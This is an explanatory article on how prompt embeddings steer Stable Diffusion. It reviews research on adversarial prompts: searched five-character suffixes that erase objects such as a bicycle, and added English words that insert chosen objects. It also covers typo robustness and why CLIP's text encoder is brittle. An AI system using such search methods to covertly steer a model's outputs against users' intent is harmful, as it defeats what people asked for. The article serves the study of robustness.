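# Why small changes to the prompt embedding change what Stable Diffusion draws

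## How does a prompt become the vectors that steer the picture?

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which turn a short written description, the prompt, into a picture. Researchers at LMU Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI released the first version in 2022. Because they published its weights, it became the usual model for studying how text-to-image models respond to prompts. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the words of the prompt into a table of numbers called the prompt embedding. The part of the model that draws receives this table instead of the words. Small changes to the words or the table can remove an object from the picture or replace it with another.

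Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, tested version 1.4 with the prompt "A black bicycle against a brick wall". The model normally draws a bicycle, but when the researchers appended a five-character string found by a search algorithm, it drew robot-like figures. They measured the change with the CLIP score. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, and the score is the cosine similarity between their outputs. Averaged over ten images, the score between the original sentence and the pictures fell from 0.293 to 0.217. The name of the robot film *WALL-E* does not explain the result on its own, though the researchers suspected a link because the string contained an E and followed the word "wall". A plain "E" in the same spot gave a score of 0.297, "WALLE" gave 0.291, and "wall-E" gave 0.285 with only an occasional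 robot.

Adding ordinary English words can also work, as nonsense strings do. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) restricted their search to English vocabulary. They show a prompt in which adding two words, or exchanging one, makes a rooster appear and the original object vanish.

### From words to 77 vectors

In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a tokenizer converts a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used byte pair encoding for this in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. The method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, until the vocabulary reaches the desired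 size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare strings as several fragments. Radford and colleagues give the vocabulary size as 49,152 in their main text and 49,408 in their list of hyperparameters; the released models use the larger number. Any string can be split into tokens, so a typing error or an invented word doesn't produce an error message.

Each of the five words in the example is common enough to have its own token. The tokenizer puts a start token before them and an end token after them, which makes seven, and then adds 70 padding tokens to reach CLIP's fixed length of 77, the figure in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021). In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the padding tokens are copies of the end token, according to *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023). Positions start at 0 with the start token, so "cat" is at 5, the end token is at 6 and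 its copies are at 7 to 76.

Next, the encoder looks up each token in a table that CLIP learned during training. The token is a row number, and the row, a vector of 768 numbers, is the token embedding. Both occurrences of "a" have the same token embedding. To distinguish them, the encoder adds a position vector to each token embedding before its first layer, a step that *TuneVLSeg* (2024) describes.

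The sums then enter the text encoder, which is a transformer. Radford and colleagues gave the encoder 12 layers in every size of CLIP and varied only its width, which is 768 in CLIP ViT-L/14, the model that supplies the encoder for Stable Diffusion 1.x. In each layer, every position takes a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions and transforms the result. A causal mask sets the weight of all positions further to the right to zero. If t₀ to t₇₆ are the tokens and e₀ to e₇₆ the output vectors, then

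eᵢ = f(t₀, t₁, …, tᵢ),

so each output depends on its own token and the earlier ones only. The vector for "cat" draws on "a photo of a", while the vector for "photo" is the same whether a cat or a teapot follows. Pictures had nothing to do with this choice. Radford and colleagues wanted to keep open the possibility of starting from a pretrained language model or adding language modelling as a second objective, and they left both to future work.

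The prompt embedding consists of the encoder's 77 output vectors, each with 768 numbers, for a total of 59,136. CLIP compares only the vector at the end token with images, and its training shapes that vector into a summary of the whole caption. Stable Diffusion passes on all 77 vectors, including those at the padding positions. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that the encoder has no padding mask, so the padding vectors also carry information from the words before them.

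Because of the causal mask, a separate word added at the end of a prompt cannot change any vector before it. The vectors at "black" and "bicycle" are therefore identical in the clean and perturbed prompts, even though the bicycle disappeared from the picture. The change that removed it must have come from the positions after "wall", which hold the new tokens, the end token and the padding.

### From the vectors to the picture

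Stable Diffusion generates images in compressed form. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the underlying design, which first trains an autoencoder to shrink images to a smaller grid and expand them again. Working on the smaller grid greatly reduces the computation needed for later steps. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Generation starts from a grid of random noise. At each step, typically one of about 50, the denoising network predicts the noise in the grid and a sampling rule removes part of it. The autoencoder's decoder then expands the final grid into pixels. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so researchers who compare two prompts usually keep the seed the same and attribute the difference between the images to the text.

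The prompt embedding enters the denoising network through cross-attention, in many layers and again at every step. Rombach and colleagues define the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

with Q = W_Q φ(z_t), K = W_K τ(y) and V = W_V τ(y). Here z_t is the noisy grid at step t, and φ(z_t) stands for the network's current features of that grid, one row per image region. The prompt is y and its embedding is τ(y). The three matrices W are learned, and d is the length of each row of Q and K. The image therefore supplies Q (the queries), and the text supplies both K (the keys) and V (the values).

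The product QKᵀ has one row for each image region and one column for each of the 77 positions in the prompt embedding. Each entry scores how well that region's query matches that position's key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax exponentiates them and rescales each row to sum to 1, and multiplication by V uses the results as weights. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes what each region receives as a linear combination of the projected text vectors. Because the weights in a row must sum to 1, increasing the weight on one position reduces the weight on others, so a new token can weaken the effect of "bicycle" without changing the vector for "bicycle". Keys and values both come from the prompt embedding, so changing a vector there changes both the weight each region gives that position and the value that gets weighted.

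Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the denoising network. Stable Diffusion instead uses CLIP's pretrained encoder, which stayed frozen during training, so errors in the generated pictures never changed the encoder's weights.

One more operation stands between the embedding and the picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed running the network twice at each step, once with the condition and once without, and exaggerating the difference:

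ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z).

In this formula, z is the noisy grid and c is the condition, here the prompt embedding. The network's noise prediction is ε(z, c) with the prompt and ε(z) without it, for which Stable Diffusion uses the embedding of an empty prompt. The number w sets the strength of the guidance, and ε̃ is the prediction that the sampler uses. The network can handle both cases only if training sometimes drops the condition; for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the developers dropped the text 10% of the time. In most software for Stable Diffusion, the "guidance scale" is 1 + w, and the original sampling script sets this scale to 7.5.

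The formula has a direct bearing on sensitivity. Suppose that a perturbation changes c into c′. On the same noisy grid the empty-prompt term cancels, and the two guided predictions differ by

ε̃(z, c′) − ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) [ε(z, c′) − ε(z, c)].

At a scale of 7.5, guidance multiplies the difference the perturbation makes to the noise prediction by 7.5. This is exact only at the first step, when two runs with the same seed still share a grid. After that, the grids differ too, which complicates the comparison. The size of the difference before multiplication can't be derived from the algebra and has to be measured experimentally.

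### Three places where a change can enter

A perturbation can alter the characters of the prompt, the token embeddings or the prompt embedding. Papers on the subject use all three, and their results are easy to confuse.

Someone typing a prompt can change only its characters, which the tokenizer converts into a selection of rows from a table of 49,408. With 75 positions free between the start token and the last end token, there are at most 49,408⁷⁵ selections, or roughly 10³⁵². These options are discrete, with no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so an algorithm searching for an effective prompt has to try out replacements. It cannot simply adjust the prompt in tiny steps, as it could with the pixels of an image. Zhang and colleagues use gradients on the token embeddings, but they still have to match each result to the nearest token in the vocabulary to get something a person could type.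 Even a single wrong letter can change the selection considerably, because it can split a common word into two or three fragments that correspond to quite different rows and shift all later words to new positions.

A program with access to the model's weights can skip the tokenizer and supply its own vectors in place of the token embeddings. Each vector can be any 768 real numbers. Textual inversion, for example, uses a few photographs of a particular object, such as a teapot, to learn a vector that represents it and can be used like a word in later prompts. The text encoder still processes the supplied vectors, so each one affects the encoder's output at its own position and at every later one.

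A change to the prompt embedding comes after the text encoder, so it does not spread to other positions. Yu and colleagues show that rewriting "a photo of a dog" as "a photo of a cat" often changes the background and composition along with the animal, even with the seed fixed. When they instead replaced only the vector at the position of "dog" with the one for "cat", the animal changed and the rest of the scene stayed largely as it was. The rewritten prompt changes more of the scene because, under the causal mask, the new word alters the vectors at positions 5 to 76, which is 72 of the 77, while the direct replacement alters one. They could also make a toy rabbit more or less fluffy by multiplying the vector for "fluffy" by a constant, a gradual adjustment that can't be made by changing the word's spelling. The evidence for these edits is largely example pictures, which show that the edits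 can work but are weaker evidence of how often they do.

Only the characters are tied to the vocabulary, because only they must pass through the lookup table. Any change to the characters that alters the tokens also alters the token embeddings and, through them, the prompt embedding. But a vector written directly into the prompt embedding may not correspond to any possible prompt. Experiments on the prompt embedding are the cleanest way to study how the denoising network responds, but they don't show what a user could cause by typing. The sizes of the changes can't be compared either, because five added characters and a shift of a given length in a 768-dimensional space have no common unit.

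### Differences between versions

Most experiments on prompt sensitivity used versions 1.4 to 2.1, which are now several years old. The text encoders changed considerably within that range and in later versions. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* announced a new text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open re-creation of CLIP. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) combined two encoders in *SDXL*. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, added a third encoder, Google's language model T5-XXL.

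| Version | Text encoder | Layer whose output the model uses | Size of prompt embedding | Padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | CLIP ViT-L/14 | final | 77 × 768 | end token |
| 2.x | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | penultimate | 77 × 1,024 | unconfirmed: end token or "!" |
| XL | CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | penultimate of both | 77 × 2,048 | end token for ViT-L/14, "!" for ViT-bigG/14 |
| 3 | the two encoders of XL, plus T5-XXL | penultimate of both CLIP models, final of T5 | 154 × 4,096 | as in XL for the CLIP models; T5 has its own padding token |

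The sources for the padding column are weaker than those for the other columns. Clement's *different pad tokens across tokenizers results in errors* reports that the two tokenizers on the official XL page use different padding tokens, and Ozaki's *special tokens map*, from an XL-type model, lists "!" for the second. The files for 2.x conflict. A copy of the 2.1 settings, *tokenizer config*, lists the end token as padding, but the size of a companion file in Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-2* repository fits "!" better. The entry for version 3 follows third-party code, *sd3 clip*.

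Stable Diffusion XL and 3 also feed the denoising network a pooled vector, a single summary of the prompt, so a perturbation can affect the picture through that vector too. Version 3 differs most from the pipeline above. Its prompt embedding places 77 vectors from T5 after the 77 from the CLIP models. T5's encoder has no causal mask, so an added word can alter the T5 vectors of the words before it. Version 3 also replaces one-way cross-attention with attention that runs in both directions between image and text, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, so the text vectors change as the picture forms.

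## How small a change is enough to alter the picture or choose a new one?

Adding five characters to the prompt turned the bicycle into robots, but most five-character additions barely change the picture. The number of characters is therefore a poor measure of the size of a change, and token embeddings and the prompt embedding need their own measures.

### The scale of each kind of change

For typed prompts, researchers usually measure the size of a change by counting the characters or words that differ, but this count is only loosely related to meaning. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a red ball" and "a red bell", which differ by one letter but describe different objects.

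Token embeddings have a length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squared entries. Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization*, plotted the norms for the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found them in a narrow band around 0.25 to 0.45. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, put the usual value at about 0.4. A vector of that length with 768 entries has a typical entry of

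0.4 / √768 ≈ 0.014.

The embedding's entries are so small that changing every one by just 0.01 is a large change. It adds up to a vector of length 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, or about 70% of the length of the embedding itself. To keep the change below 5%, a program would have to move each entry by less than about 0.0007.

Replacing one token with another is a large step on this scale. Two vectors of length 0.4 with cosine similarity c are 0.4 × √(2 − 2c) apart, which is 0.57 for unrelated vectors (c = 0) and 0.25 for quite similar ones (c = 0.8). Typing a different word therefore moves the token embedding by a distance comparable to its own length. Only a program that writes vectors directly can make much smaller changes.

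Textual inversion can make a token embedding much longer than usual, because nothing limits its norm during training. Kim and colleagues report that learned embeddings often have norms above 20, about 50 times the usual value. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in a Stable Diffusion model with the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, the learned embedding was more than 50 times as long as the average embedding of ordinary attribute words. An experiment that replaces only one vector may therefore change the encoder's input enormously.

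When the learned embedding for a particular dog is too long, a prompt for a painting of that dog in a santa hat may produce the dog without the hat. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's rescaling of each vector to a standard size before processing it. If the token embedding has length m, the share of the position vector in the rescaled sum shrinks roughly as 1/m. They trained a small classifier to recover a token's position from the rescaled vector, and it was right every time for ordinary embeddings and almost never for overlong ones. Each layer of the encoder also adds an update of limited size, which changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. The average change was 21° per layer for the overlong embeddings and 34° for embeddings learned at ordinary length. The other words in the prompt therefore have little influence on an overlong vector, which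 can dominate the picture.

Alaluf and colleagues fixed the vector's length during training, making the vector for a particular teapot as long as the one for the ordinary word "teapot". The model then followed the rest of the prompt better and still drew the right teapot. Kim and colleagues report that shortening the vector after training restores only part of the lost detail and can make the object less recognisable, even though the vector's direction carries most of the meaning.

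The best indication of scale for the prompt embedding comes from another part of the same experiments on version 1.4. Alaluf and colleagues trained a small network to produce two vectors for each object. The first enters the text encoder in place of a token embedding. They scale the second to 20% of the length of the encoder's output vector at the object's position, then add it to that vector. An addition of that size can turn a vector by at most arcsin 0.2, or about 11.5°. For one object, a bird carved from stone, the first vector alone produced pictures that resembled a real bird, while adding the second produced pictures of a stone bird.

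They used the enlarged vector only for the values in cross-attention and left the keys unchanged, so the addition did not directly change how much weight each image region gave to the position. An 11° turn in one of 77 vectors was enough to change what the bird was made of, but did not turn it into something else. A randomly chosen addition of the same length would probably do much less, because the network had learned these two vectors together for exactly this division of labour.

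### Five added characters

The bicycle was one of 20 prompts that Zhuang and colleagues tested on version 1.4. For each prompt x, they looked for a version x′ with five added characters that minimises

cos(τ(x), τ(x′)),

where τ is the vector that CLIP's text encoder assigns to a text. The search moves the text as far as possible from its original place in CLIP's space, and the researchers ran the denoising network only afterwards, to see what it would draw. They compared three search methods with randomly chosen characters and measured the CLIP score between the original prompt and the resulting pictures, ten for each prompt.

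| Added characters | Average CLIP score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.022 |
| Random | 0.271 | 0.021 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.039 |
| Gradient-based search | 0.226 | 0.041 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.042 |

Random characters lowered the score by 0.006, which is small compared with the ordinary variation between pictures. The genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and selects candidate strings, lowered it by 0.074, about twelve times as much. All the additions had the same length, so the difference comes entirely from which characters they contained. With 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, the algorithm examined only about a thousand strings per prompt, of the nearly eight billion that the 95 printable keyboard characters allow.

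The bicycle prompt's score fell by 0.076, which was fairly typical. The plain "E" and the two spellings of the film's name changed the score by at most 0.008, about as little as random characters did. The larger standard deviations for the searched strings suggest that some pictures changed drastically and others hardly at all.

A drop in the score means the picture no longer fits the prompt, but the search doesn't control what replaces the lost content. Zhuang and colleagues gained some control by restricting the search to what they call steerable key dimensions, the entries of the CLIP vector that respond consistently when a particular phrase is present.

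To find the entries for "a young man", they had ChatGPT write ten sentences about different scenes, all ending in "and a young man", and then removed the ending from each. Let sᵢ be a full sentence, sᵢ′ its shortened version and dᵢ = τ(sᵢ) − τ(sᵢ′) the difference between their vectors. Dimension j counts as a key dimension, written Iⱼ = 1, if

|Σᵢ sign(dᵢⱼ)| > εn,

with n = 10 sentences and a threshold ε of 0.9. Each sentence thus casts a vote on whether the phrase raises or lowers entry j. The sum of ten such votes can be 10 or 8 but not 9, so in practice the vote has to be unanimous. If the signs were coin tosses, that would happen with probability 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512, and only one or two of 768 dimensions would pass by luck.

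Even though all ten pairs agree, the selected entries may not represent a young man. In every pair, the full sentence is also longer than its partner and mentions a second subject after "and". A comparison with ten sentences ending in another phrase of the same form would show whether the entries respond to the young man or to these other differences.

With the key dimensions in hand, the search minimises

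cos(τ(x) ⊙ I, τ(x′) ⊙ I),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and so sets all the other dimensions to zero. The aim is now to erase one part of the scene and leave the rest alone. The researchers measured success with the CLIP score between the pictures and a sentence naming the part to be erased. It fell from 0.229 to 0.186 with the genetic algorithm and only to 0.223 with random characters. In their examples, the bicycle disappears while the brick wall stays, and a plate disappears from under an apple. The scores cover only the erased object, so the evidence that the rest of the scene survived consists of these pictures. Zhuang and colleagues call the method a targeted attack, but the target is something to remove. It does not determine which object appears instead.

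### Adding a chosen object

Putting a chosen object into the picture is a stricter test than removing one, because a random failure to draw the original object no longer counts as success. For example, a change that turns a dog into a cat succeeds if the aim is only to remove the dog, but fails if the aim is to produce a toucan.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on version 2.1. They had ChatGPT write 100 short sentences of the form "an object is doing something somewhere", and they chose ten target objects, among them a toucan, a mushroom, a pizza, a tractor and a peony. Their search looks for English words that bring the prompt's CLIP vector close to the CLIP vectors of ten reference pictures of the target. It minimises

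L = (1/10) Σᵤ (1 − cos(fᵤ, f)),

where fᵤ is the vector of reference picture u and f that of the changed prompt. The researchers excluded the target's name and its closest relatives in meaning from the search. They then generated ten images for each combination of prompt and target.

| Change to the prompt | Target appears in at least one of ten images | Average share of images with the target |
|---|---|---|
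| None | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 word added | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 2 words added | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 words added | 24.4% | 11.0% |
| 4 words added | 30.3% | 14.9% |
| 5 words added | 35.1% | 17.9% |
| Words other than nouns replaced | 44.8% | 25.7% |

One word is rarely enough. Even with five words, nearly two thirds of the combinations never produced the target in ten attempts. The success rates in the middle column are higher because of the repeated attempts, so the right-hand column is more relevant to a user who generates a single picture.

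Successes cluster in certain prompts. If every image had the same independent 17.9% chance of showing the target, about 86% of the combinations would show it at least once in ten images, but only 35.1% do. The choice of words therefore matters more than the starting noise. The noise still matters, because where five added words work at all, they work in about half of the images (17.9/35.1).

Replacing words was more effective than adding five, but it is hardly a small change. The method keeps the nouns but may replace the verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs, which can make up much of a sentence of at most 12 words. Replacing only the prepositions gave a success rate of 7.3%, only the adjectives and adverbs 8.3%, and only the verbs 14.7%. Zhang and colleagues infer that verbs have a special role in the structure of a prompt. But the comparison doesn't hold the number of replaced words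 constant, so part of the difference may come from how many words of each kind the sentences contain.

The prompts with added words were closer to the reference pictures in CLIP's space (average similarity 0.318) than those with replaced words (0.282), but they produced the target less often, so similarity to the target can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is the causal mask, which lets a replaced verb early in the sentence change the vectors of the nouns after it but prevents words added at the end from changing them.

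The quality of the search matters as much here as it did for the five characters. Zhang and colleagues ran two earlier methods under the same restrictions, and these reached 4.8% and 2.9% with five added words. Their own method needed only one added word to do as well as the better of the two.

The researchers also tried to change the style of the picture to animation, oil painting, sketch or watercolour while keeping the object, which was evidently difficult. Unchanged prompts produced the wanted style at least once in ten images in 17.5% of cases, a much higher starting point than for objects. Adding five words raised this to 28.3%, while the share of images that still showed the original object fell from 93.2% to 87.8%. When the search no longer had to preserve the object, the style figure rose to 66.5%, but only 71.4% of images still showed the object.

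### What the successful prompts had in common

Zhang and colleagues then made three observations about the prompts that worked. The first is that many of the words have a recognisable connection to the target that the exclusion list had missed. For a rooster, the search found the Spanish word for chicken; for a pizza, a colloquial abbreviation; and for a tractor, the name of a manufacturer. It also found English words with a second meaning, such as one that is also the name of an aircraft.

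This makes some of the results less surprising. If the prompt contains a tractor brand and the model draws a tractor, the image fits the word's meaning, and many people would draw the same thing. The original subject often vanishes even though the prompt still names it, which is harder to explain. The success rates count both kinds of result, and they would probably fall if the exclusion list covered foreign words and brand names.

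Changed prompts also succeeded more often when CLIP, the text encoder, classified the whole text as belonging to the target category. Prompts that passed this check produced the target in at least one of ten images 66.9% of the time, against 21.8% for all changed prompts, averaged over one to five added words. The 21.8% figure includes the prompts that passed, so the gap between those that passed and those that failed must be even larger.

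Among prompts that passed the check, the success rate rose from 60.0% with one added word to 74.3% with five. The overall rate rose sevenfold, from 4.8% to 35.1%, so most of that increase cannot come from a higher success rate among prompts that passed. Either more prompts passed as words were added, or more succeeded without passing. With one added word, at most 8% of prompts can have passed (4.8/60.0), because otherwise the successes among them would exceed the total. With five, the limit is 47% (35.1/74.3).

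CLIP's classification of the text is a good but imperfect predictor. Depending on the number of words, between 26% and 43% of the prompts that passed never produced the target in ten images. Something after the text encoder's summary must also affect the outcome.

The third observation is that the general outline of the new object is apparently in place at the first denoising step. The grid is still pure noise at this point, but cross-attention in the denoising network already assigns weights to each image region. Zhang and colleagues displayed the weights from the network's first block as a picture, called an attention map. They inspected these maps by eye for all the successful prompts with one added word, and could recognise the category of the final image in 83.6% of cases.

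The 83.6% figure covers only successful combinations of prompt and target, so it does not measure how well the first map predicts success. There is no corresponding figure for prompts that failed, and if their first maps also resembled the target fairly often, the map would not explain much. The sample may also be small. If the researchers tested all 1,000 combinations, a success rate of 4.8% leaves only about 50 successes. The people judging the maps may also have known what they were looking for. An early outline is still a plausible sign of how the change takes effect.

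A more general problem is that both the search and the scoring rely on CLIP. The search selects words for their CLIP similarity to pictures of a tractor, and a CLIP classifier then labels the new picture as a tractor or not. If CLIP wrongly matches a certain texture to a tractor, for instance, the search could find words that produce that texture, and the classifier would count the result as a success. The 0.3% rate for unchanged prompts makes frequent false positives on ordinary pictures unlikely, but no search has tuned those prompts to CLIP. Zhuang and colleagues also use CLIP for both steps, though their score compares the image with the original prompt and never uses the altered text. The example pictures in both papers leave little doubt that the effect is real, but ratings by people who did not know the prompts would better show how often it occurs.

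### Random changes

Most users make mistakes at random, and for a geometrical reason these should alter the picture much less than the worst changes of the same size that a search can find. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 has a typical component of only 1/√768 ≈ 0.036 along any given direction. If the picture responds mainly to movement in one direction, a random change to a token embedding therefore has about 1/28 of the effect of a well-aimed change of the same length. If the random change is spread over all 59,136 numbers of the prompt embedding in version 1.x, the ratio is about 1/243. These ratios are only a rough guide, because real models are neither linear nor sensitive to a single direction, but they show why a model can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under a much smaller change found by a search.

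Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation*, applied random changes to the prompt embedding of Stable Diffusion XL and 3. They made these changes after the text encoder because a test of the whole model mixes the encoder's faults with those of the image generator. One method, masking, replaces randomly selected vectors with zeros. The other multiplies each entry of the selected vectors by its own random number. For one long, detailed prompt in version 3, applying the second method to only 10% of the vectors completely distorted the picture.

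The experiment changed only ten per cent of the vectors, but it multiplied their entries by random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. This makes a vector about 100 times as long and reverses the sign of roughly half its entries. The addition that turned the bird to stone was a fifth of the length of one vector, so each of these changes was some 500 times larger relative to the vector's length. The result shows that a few extreme vectors affect version 3's output even when the rest are unchanged, but not how the model responds to small errors.

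Masking a word by setting its vector to zeros is a gentler change, but it doesn't have the same effect as deleting the word. In Stable Diffusion XL's cross-attention, a zero vector produces a key and a value that are both zero. The zero key gives a score of 0, which the softmax turns into a positive weight. The masked position therefore still takes a share of the attention but adds nothing to the output.

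Martirosyan and Karmanov intended both methods to imitate spelling mistakes, and they also show a few real ones. Version 3 drew a person after they removed one letter from both "dog" and "black" in a short prompt. These are single examples. A real spelling mistake also goes through the text encoder, which is unlikely to turn it into a vector of zeros or a vector 100 times too long.

The two researchers then fine-tuned both models on photographs of eleven objects, with and without these random changes, and tested them with misspelled prompts. They report that training with the changes gave better results in 65% of cases for version 3 and 66% for XL. Their detailed results for a vase in version 3 suggest that they counted a case as better if either type of change improved the result. Of 15 misspelled prompts, the model trained with masking beat the ordinary one on 5, and the model trained with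 noise beat it on 8. At least one of the two beat it on 10, which matches the 67% they report for the vase. If all three models were equally good, at least one of the two would beat the ordinary one in about two-thirds of cases by chance, so 65% counted this way is not evidence of improvement.

ProTIP is a more systematic attempt to measure random errors. Zhang, Tang and colleagues asked how often a random typing error changes the pictures, where earlier work had mostly asked whether a harmful change exists. For a prompt x, they define robustness as

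R(x, γ) = Σ Pr(x′) · 1[P(Y | x′) = P(Y | x)],

where the sum runs over altered prompts x′ whose CLIP similarity to x is at least γ. Pr(x′) is the probability that the random process generates x′, and P(Y | x) is the distribution of images that the model produces for x. The bracket counts as 1 if the two distributions are the same and as 0 if they differ. R is therefore the probability that a random error leaves the model's output unchanged.

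The researchers estimated these distributions from samples because nobody can observe them directly. They took captions from a standard collection of photographs and inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters in 10% or 20% of the words. For each altered prompt, they generated a batch of images and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the original prompt. They counted the alteration as harmful if these scores were significantly lower than the scores of images generated from the original prompt. The test runs for up to five rounds and stops early when the answer is clear, which saves a lot of computation.

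When 10% of the words in one prompt contained errors, 347 of 400 random alterations (87%) left the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 statistically unchanged. The share fell when 20% of the words contained errors. For a prompt that the researchers used as an illustration, the model met a robustness target of 0.8 at the 10% error rate but missed it at 20%.

Other prompts did worse on average. Over 36 randomly selected prompts at the 10% rate, the test classified an average of about 103 alterations per prompt as harmful and 266 as harmless before the final round. If each prompt again had 400 alterations, at least 26% of them changed the output. The corresponding figures are 27% for version 1.4 and 28% for SDXL-Turbo, a faster model derived from Stable Diffusion XL. Results varied so much between prompts that these differences between versions mean little. Most ordinary typing errors were harmless,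 but exceptions were common.

ProTIP's figures may understate the true share of harmful typing errors. The test detects harm by a drop in the CLIP score, which indicates that the pictures fit the original prompt less well. If a typing error moves a dog from the left of the picture to the right, or swaps one park for another, the score may stay the same and the test will not count the error as harmful. The similarity threshold γ may also lower the estimate. It is meant to exclude alterations that change the meaning, such as "ball" to "bell", but the test measures similarity with CLIP's own text encoder. A misspelling that a human reader would barely notice may change the encoder's output so much that the misspelling falls below the threshold and is left out of the calculation.

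Zhang, Tang and colleagues also ran three automatic correction tools on the altered prompts before passing them to the model. All three could improve robustness, and the simplest, a spelling corrector called Autocorrect, did best overall. Spelling correction works because random errors usually produce words that are not in any dictionary. It would not help against English words selected by a search, because they are already spelled correctly.

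## What in CLIP's training leaves its text encoder sensitive?

A spelling corrector changes the prompt before the text encoder reads it, but the encoder itself stays as CLIP's training left it. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, collected four explanations of why that training might produce an encoder that reacts strongly to small changes in wording:

- CLIP can match captions with images while treating each caption as an unordered bag of words.
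- Text vectors and image vectors lie in separate regions, with a gap between them.
- The vectors lie on a thin shell whose centre is far from the origin.
- One space shared by texts and images may be unable to represent everything that a caption expresses.

Tran and Rossetto took these explanations from earlier papers without testing them, so the evidence has to come from the original experiments. Sensitivity here means that the encoder's output changes a lot when the meaning of the text stays the same. The original experiments often concern a different fault, where the output hardly changes even though the meaning does.

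### What the loss rewards

In each training step, CLIP processes a batch of N images and their N captions. The image encoder turns image i into a vector xᵢ and the text encoder turns caption j into a vector yⱼ. CLIP scales both to length 1, so the product xᵢ · yⱼ is their cosine similarity. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the loss for finding each image's caption as

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ].

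The fraction in brackets is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption among all the captions in the batch. A second loss of the same form covers matching each caption to its image, and training minimises the average of the two. The temperature τ is a learned number that ended at 1/100, which makes the loss very sensitive to small differences in similarity. Raising a caption's similarity to the image by 0.01 multiplies its odds by 2.7, and raising it by 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

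A batch might contain four images with the captions "the horse is eating the grass", "a black bicycle", "a bowl of soup" and "a red kite". If every image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the others, the loss per image is log(1 + 3e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.00014. If the text encoder ignored word order, "the grass is eating the horse" would have the same vector as the first caption, but the loss would still be 0.00014 because the swapped sentence is not in the batch.

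Adding the swapped sentence as a fifth caption raises the loss for the horse picture to log(2 + 3e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.69, because both sentences have a similarity of 0.30 to the picture and so get equal probability. If the encoder gave the swapped sentence a similarity of 0.25 instead, the loss would fall to 0.007. Word order therefore affects the loss a great deal, but only when a batch contains another caption with the same words in a different order.

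Such rivals are rare. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs, in batches of 32,768 according to *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025). Even if one of those pairs had the swapped sentence as its caption, it would share a batch with the horse picture only about once in 12,000 passes through the data. If one image in a thousand had such a rival in its batch, ignoring word order would add only about 0.0007 to the average loss. A large batch does require finer distinctions than a batch of four. To keep the loss per image at 0.01 against 32,767 equally similar rivals, the correct caption's similarity to the image must be 0.15 higher than theirs. But an encoder can gain much of that margin by recognising more words, without learning how they fit together.

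The loss also has no term that compares one text with another. A caption and its misspelling get similar vectors only if both spellings accompanied similar images in training, or if the network generalises from one to the other. The loss doesn't constrain the vectors of strings that never occur in captions, such as the five characters that removed the bicycle. The encoder can therefore overreact to unfamiliar strings, but it won't necessarily, since a network can also respond smoothly to strings it wasn't trained on.

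### Captions as bags of words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how much CLIP uses word order. For 23,937 images, the model had to choose between a correct description of a relation and the same description with the two objects swapped, as in the horse example. In another 28,748 cases, the incorrect description swapped attributes, so that "the black jacket and the blue sky" became "the blue jacket and the black sky". Two further tests used captions from COCO and Flickr30k, both collections of captioned photographs, and offered four scrambled versions beside each original.

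The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included close but incorrect matches, which ordinary batches lack. They added a copy of each caption with some of its words swapped, and they put similar images in the same batch.

| Test | Guessing | Original CLIP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
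| Word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

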